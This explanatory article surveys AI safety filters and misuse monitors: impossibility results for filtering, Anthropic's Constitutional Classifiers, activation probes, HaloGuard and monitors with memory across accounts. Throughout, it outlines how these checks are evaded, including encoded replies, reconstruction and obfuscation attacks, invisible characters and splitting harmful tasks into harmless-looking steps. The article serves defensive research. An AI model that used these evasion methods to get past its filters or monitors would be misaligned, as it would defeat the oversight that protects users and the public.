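In the proof, the answer contains a hidden puzzle that is too hard for the model or the filter to solve. Only the measure of harm, which represents the answer's eventual effects in the world, can solve it. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain clients. They acknowledge that if harm is easy to recognise, a filter is trivial to build. The theorem is therefore more relevant to answers with obscure long-term effects than to readable weapons instructions.

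Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) reply to this part in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They object that the altered model and the altered measure of harm communicate through a covert channel that the filter can't detect. This violates their own requirement of "completeness", that a system should give acceptable answers when nobody is attacking it.

The objection narrows the theorem but doesn't refute it. A company with good reason to trust its model can assume completeness, but an outsider who suspects the model is malicious can't. Villa and colleagues also accept that, in practice, a good filter may have to be about as complex as the model it checks.

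### Worst cases and real attempts

The proofs establish that some undetectable text exists. They don't show how often real attackers find such text, how much effort it takes, or how much worse a model's answers become when it works with disguised text.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues added small experiments to the final version of their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). They gave 1,097 known jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules) to two filters. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through, and Google's ShieldGemma let 79% through. They then passed those prompts to three models that others had retrained to answer harmful questions, and ran the same filters on the answers. Multiplying the two pass rates shows that 20% to 23% of the original prompts got past both of Llama Guard's checks, and 66% to 71% got past both of ShieldGemma's.

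Simple encodings raised the share of prompts that Llama Guard missed to between 66% and 88%, and the share that ShieldGemma missed to between 78% and 92%, depending on the encoding. These results don't test the theorem, because none of the encodings was a time-lock puzzle. A small filter could probably learn to recognise a simple encoding without more computing power. An answer that passes a filter may also be useless or harmless.

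In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues argued that filtering is a security problem that better machine learning won't solve. They recommended using access controls to limit what untrusted users and data can reach and, for some uses, allowing only outputs from a fixed, approved list. In their 2024 version, they still call current approaches "fundamentally flawed", but admit that AI developers may settle for evidence from tests instead of guarantees.

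Ball and colleagues first concluded that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, so safety has to be part of the model itself. They dropped the phrase about intelligence and judgment from the title and abstract of the final version, which concludes that spending on safety must at least match spending on capability and that government auditors should have access to a model's weights. The case for access follows fairly directly from the theorem, but the case for equal spending doesn't, because a theorem about much weaker filters can't show how much computing power would be enough.

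Gluch was less guarded in an interview. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), he said the work gives a resounding no to the question of whether people can align a language model from outside without understanding how it works. That is true if "align" means guaranteeing safety for every possible model, but it doesn't mean that a filter on a particular model is useless.

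One proof shows that no fixed set of guardrails resists every adaptive attack. Based on this result, NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that organisations keep monitoring and updating their defences.

### What perfect routing would fix

These proofs hold even if the router makes no mistakes. A program with undecidable behaviour is a problem for the code detector even when the router correctly sends it there. If a model disguises a program as a poem, a router that sends the text to the prose detector has identified the format correctly.

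| Limit | Would perfect routing remove it? | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure can predict every program's behaviour | No | Refusing programs the filter can't verify |
| The recipient can decode a disguised answer | No | Judging the request and answer together |
| Permitted pieces form a forbidden whole | Only if the router separated the pieces | Keeping pieces together and linking related requests |
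| The filter has too little computing time | No | A more powerful filter, or access to the model's internals |

Recognising a format is usually much easier than recognising harm. A program can always determine whether a text contains a fenced code block under the CommonMark rules, so Rice's theorem does not explain why a router would get this wrong. The mistakes that let attackers past Gmail's router and Copilot's link filter were not caused by undecidability or time-lock puzzles.

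The proofs do affect a router meant to find anything that *some* recipient could turn into code, because by the decoding argument every text would qualify. Jana and Shmatikov's union of parsers was already impractical, but it covered only a limited number of real applications.

The computing-power theorem matters most for the part of a filter with the least computing time, often the router or the first stage of a cascade. A more powerful detector later in the system can't catch content that this part has already cleared.

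A router that splits one answer into code and prose creates its own composition problem. This problem is easier to fix than the one in the sales example because the filter starts with all the pieces together, while the company would have had to connect separate conversations.

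## Filters that judge the whole conversation, 2025–2026

A filter can avoid splitting up an answer by giving one detector the whole answer and the request that produced it. Anthropic adopted this design after trying a simpler one. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025, used two detectors for Claude, one for requests and one for replies.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one detector for requests and another for replies. A language model wrote the training examples from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. Unlike scanners that look only inside code fences, both detectors checked text in any format, so there was no format router to exploit. But the reply detector checked replies without the request, so the system still judged the two parts of the conversation separately.

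After every token, the reply detector estimated whether the complete reply would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the reply.

Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype, and none got answers to all ten test questions. One reported jailbreak seemed to work, but only because a bug let through up to 128 tokens after the detector had raised an alarm.

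The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to use. A revised version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase Anthropic described as not statistically significant. The revised version increased computation by 23.7% and cut the success rate of a set of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

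A public trial in February 2025 went less well. Over seven days, 339 people got past at least one of eight questions, and four got past all eight. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. The trial was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough.

### Two weaknesses

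In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported two kinds of attack that got past the paired detectors. A reconstruction attack spreads harmful content across segments that look harmless, and the model puts it back together. An output obfuscation attack gets the model to word its reply so that it looks harmless when read without the request.

Anthropic had partly foreseen the second kind. Sharma and colleagues had trained the request detector to block attempts to set up a code for the reply. But if the request detector missed such an attempt, the reply detector had no access to the code's definition.

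Disguises also make a model less capable, an effect that the proofs about text filters don't measure. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy was 74.2% without a disguise, 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with another.

The questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. The model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first disguise and 49% under the second. An attacker using the first would get mostly useless chemistry. The second is more worrying, and the gap between them suggests that attackers could find disguises that lower the model's score even less. The test didn't include disguises that depend on the request for their meaning, so it doesn't show how much those would lower the score.

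### Reading the request and the reply together

Let $x$ be the request and $y$ the reply. The first system blocked an exchange if

$$r(x) > a \quad \text{or} \quad s(y) > b,$$

where $r$ and $s$ are the two detectors' scores and $a$ and $b$ are thresholds. An exchange classifier calculates a single score, $e(x, y)$, from both texts.

The difference matters when a reply could be harmless or harmful depending on the question. "Double the second ingredient and wait an hour" could answer a question about bread or about poison. A detector that reads only replies has to treat both cases alike, so it must either block many harmless cooking answers or allow instructions for making poison.

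The exchange classifier first judges the request alone, then reads the reply together with the request, in batches as the model writes it. Reading the reply also helps against reconstruction attacks, because the model often reassembles the scattered pieces in a form that the classifier has learned to recognise. Cunningham and colleagues used a detector built for requests and gave it the replies as well, so they didn't have to train a new one.

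Paid outsiders again attacked each system. A serious failure meant that a single attack method got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The paired detectors had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries. The exchange classifier had two in 226,000, less than half the rate, but it cost 50% more to run because a larger model read the replies.

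These counts are small. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the queries. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and each failure was equally likely to occur on any query, that classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 failures about 25% of the time by chance. Attack times also suggest that the exchange classifier was harder to beat. Attackers found four methods that got all eight questions answered despite the paired detectors, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own estimates. They found only one such method against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

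### Making it affordable

Cunningham and colleagues then put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the large one, in the cascade that passes on about 10% of traffic. This system used less than a fifth as much computing power as the single exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from replacing the large classifier with a newer, more efficient one, which had already cut the computing power used by two-thirds.

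The cascade had five serious failures in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the exchange classifier. No paid tester found a method that got answers to all eight questions. However, according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty measures what its participants can do in the time they are willing to spend, and a well-funded attacker may be able to do much more.

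The first stage of Anthropic's cascade looks for suspicious exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's two-stage filters, which begin with a fast classifier that looks for sensitive topics, such as biology. A topic filter is easier to build and explain, but if a user disguises the topic, the conversation could in principle never reach the second stage.

### The internal probe

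The last version replaces the first-stage classifier with a probe, a very small detector that reads the numbers Claude computes internally as it processes text. At token $t$, let $\psi_t$ be the list of these numbers, called activations, from every layer of the model. The probe calculates

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot \psi_t + b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned in training and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability of harm.

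The probe reuses what the model has already computed, so it adds very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that Cunningham and colleagues use as an example, a probe of all the layers takes about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about eight billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe is harder than the formula suggests, because the training labels describe whole exchanges but the probe has to assess them while the model is still writing. If two exchanges begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would label the shared opening harmful once and harmless once, so the probe would learn to assign it a 50% probability of harm.

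Cunningham and colleagues solved this by averaging the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and weighting each position's training error by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. A position that the probe considers harmless gets almost no weight, so the probe can call the opening harmless without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a lot of weight, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop a reply.

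On about 7,000 stored jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as the separate classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two also made different mistakes, and their scores agreed less than those of two separate classifiers did, so combining them helped more than adding another classifier of the same kind. By contrast, the antivirus products of 2012 often shared the same blind spots.

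In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The table compares the four systems.

| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Failures per million | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
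|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply detectors | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the classifiers add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The reduction in additional computing is the clearest result in the table.

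The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that, and the cascade refused even less than the final system. These rates come from different weeks and different models, and they count every refusal, including the correct ones.

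The three systems that read both sides of the conversation had eight serious failures in 993,000 queries combined. If they were no better than the paired detectors, a result at least this good would occur only about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that reading both sides improves security, although the bounties, half of the questions and the protected models changed between tests.

The final system failed once, after 30 hours of work, in a test that totalled about 1,700 hours. Anthropic said in January 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it. This isn't strong evidence that none exists, because the test included about a third as many queries as the cascade's, and experts broke the cascade.

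A probe also requires access to the model's activations, so companies that rent a model over the internet cannot use one. They need a separate filter that reads text.

### Training a filter to ignore the wrapping

In July 2026, the company Astroware and India's Karunya Institute released *HaloGuard 1.0*, a filter modelled on Constitutional Classifiers. Anyone can download its weights. It judges only requests, so it can't catch a reply whose meaning depends on the request.

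Its most relevant feature is its treatment of format. The training data includes requests wrapped in code blocks, tables, JSON and various encodings, and the developers applied the same wrappers to harmful and harmless examples. Suppose a training set has 1,000 requests of each kind, and 300 of the harmful ones are in code blocks but none of the harmless ones are. A classifier could then learn that a code block always means harm. If 300 of the harmless requests are in code blocks too, the code block predicts nothing:

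$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{code block}) = \frac{300}{300 + 300} = P(\text{harmful}).$$

The classifier has to use the content instead. The developers treated vocabulary the same way, pairing harmful requests with legitimate ones that cover the same topic and use many of the same words.

HaloGuard's developers at first translated only the harmful training examples into other languages, and the classifier became almost certain that the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" was unsafe. Balancing the languages reduced this problem but didn't remove it. The smaller version of HaloGuard still wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless requests in Indian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in a group of mostly European languages.

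The developers blame a shortage of harmful examples in the two worst groups, but their figures don't fit this explanation well. Harmful examples made up 28.7% of the Indian-language data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25.4% of the data in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the false alarm rate was 22.5%. Whatever the cause, including a surface feature in training examples of both classes doesn't guarantee that a classifier will ignore it.

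On seven English benchmarks, the smaller version averaged an F1 score of 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best other open filter tested. It missed 9.5% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The developers argue that most of the misses were labelling errors in the benchmarks, but they judged this by their own constitution. The larger version scored about 92, though its false alarm rate is given as 3.5% in one part of the report and 4.7% in another.

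These scores don't measure how much the matched wrappers contributed. Measuring this would require training a second model without them and testing both on wrapped requests. The developers describe the encodings as a way to make common disguises familiar to the classifier, not to teach it to decode anything.

For long inputs, HaloGuard checks overlapping windows and flags the whole input if any window looks unsafe. With windows of 1,024 tokens that advance by 512, every passage of up to 513 tokens fits entirely within at least one window. But the filter judges each window alone, so it can't combine pieces from different windows that look harmful only together.

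### Unread, or read and passed

A disguised request can get past a filter because the filter failed to interpret it, or because the filter detected the harmful content and still returned a verdict of safe. More training on verdicts can fix the second failure but not the first.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to separate the two failures in two open filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Using only plain text, they trained a probe to recognise harmful content from a filter's activations. They then disguised 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of 19 ways, and recorded the probe's result and the filter's verdict on each disguised version in the same run. If the probe found harmful content but the filter answered "safe", the filter had apparently read the request and passed it.

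Most of the work went into checking whether the probe was detecting content at all. Its results passed a standard significance test for 17 of the 19 disguises on Llama Guard and 12 on WildGuard. But the harmful requests were longer on average, so the probe could score well by detecting length. Correcting for length reduced the counts to six on Llama Guard and seven on WildGuard. Further checks, including one that stopped the probe from recognising requests it had trained on, left three disguises for each filter.

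The largest apparent finding did not hold up. Llama Guard blocked none of the harmful requests in one cipher, though a probe appeared to show that it understood 77% of them. The model Llama Guard is built on couldn't decode that cipher at all, so the probe was almost certainly detecting something other than meaning.

When the researchers inserted invisible characters, Llama Guard read and passed about eight of every 100 harmful requests, and WildGuard about seven. Llama Guard missed 17 in total and WildGuard missed 29, so these cases make up roughly half of Llama Guard's misses and a quarter of WildGuard's. Zhang and colleagues treat both figures as lower bounds. Across repeated runs, the results ranged from 2 to 16 for Llama Guard and from 2 to 14 for WildGuard.

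Zhang and colleagues can't explain why real ciphers get past the filters. Neither filter blocked more than two of 100 harmful requests in any cipher, but the probe wasn't reliable on these requests, so they list the cases as unmeasured. They also note that finding harmful content in a filter's activations doesn't prove that the filter could have used it for its verdict. Testing this would require removing the information and checking whether the verdict changes.

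The two filters sometimes behaved very differently. For one disguise, Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful requests and WildGuard blocked none, so a company that tested one filter on a particular disguise would learn little about how the other handles it. WildGuard blocked 45 of 100 harmless requests in plain text and Llama Guard blocked 23, although these requests were deliberately close in topic to the harmful ones.

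A filter can also misidentify the text it is meant to judge, according to *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026).

### Tasks divided over many turns

Reading one request with its reply doesn't help much against a harmful task divided into harmless-looking steps. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a benchmark of 253 such tasks, each in three to nine steps. Three filters that received the steps one at a time labelled about 97% of them harmless. This doesn't mean the filters were bad, because the researchers had designed the steps to look harmless. If each step had an independent 3% chance of raising an alarm, a six-step task would raise at least one about

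$$1 - 0.97^6 \approx 17\%$$

of the time.

A monitor that reads the whole conversation can do much better. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 set-ups on about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents. Some transcripts contained divided tasks, and others contained prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the agent reads, as in EchoLeak.

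The best monitors judged what the agent was doing as well as what people and tools had said to it. They scored 0.95 for divided tasks and 0.99 for injections. The score is the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Monitors that judged the content of the messages scored 0.52 for injections.

These scores count an alarm at any point, even after the agent has sent stolen data to an attacker. Pramod and colleagues therefore marked a window in each harmful transcript, from when the agent first committed to anything harmful until it carried out the overall goal, and counted only alarms inside that window. Every monitor did poorly on divided tasks by this measure, even though the typical window for those tasks was ten messages long, compared with two for injections.

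The measure gives early alarms a score of zero, even though they would prevent the harm. A company might accept many early alarms for weapons research, but they would be a nuisance for an office assistant. The monitors could also raise false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, far more than a popular service could tolerate.

An attacker can also spread the steps over separate conversations or accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* describes people who sought remote jobs under false identities and asked a model separately for help with cover letters and with interview questions. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign against thirty targets in which the attackers divided the work into innocent-looking tasks for Claude. The company uncovered the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

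In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that, at modest false alarm rates, an ordinary monitor caught essentially every hacking task divided within one conversation but only about 20% of those spread across accounts.

Their own monitor adds memory by scoring each new request for suspicion and then grouping it with similar requests from any account. When a group accumulates enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together to determine whether they belong to one attack. This two-stage cascade adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

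| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With memory | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |

An attack counts as caught in the table if the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests, so the ordinary monitor does better here than it did at recognising individual conversations.

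Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked, and Brown and colleagues used the failures to improve it. The memory also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people who try one jailbreak usually try variations of it, even after switching accounts. The monitor caught all 29 attempts to divide a task within one conversation. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard enough can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

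False alarms are the main obstacle to using such a monitor widely. At a rate of 1.47%, it would wrongly refuse 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. Anthropic's final system refused about 500 of every million requests, counting both correct and mistaken refusals. The benefit of memory also shrank as harmless traffic grew, and on a large service harmless conversations probably outnumber attacks by far more than 100 to one.
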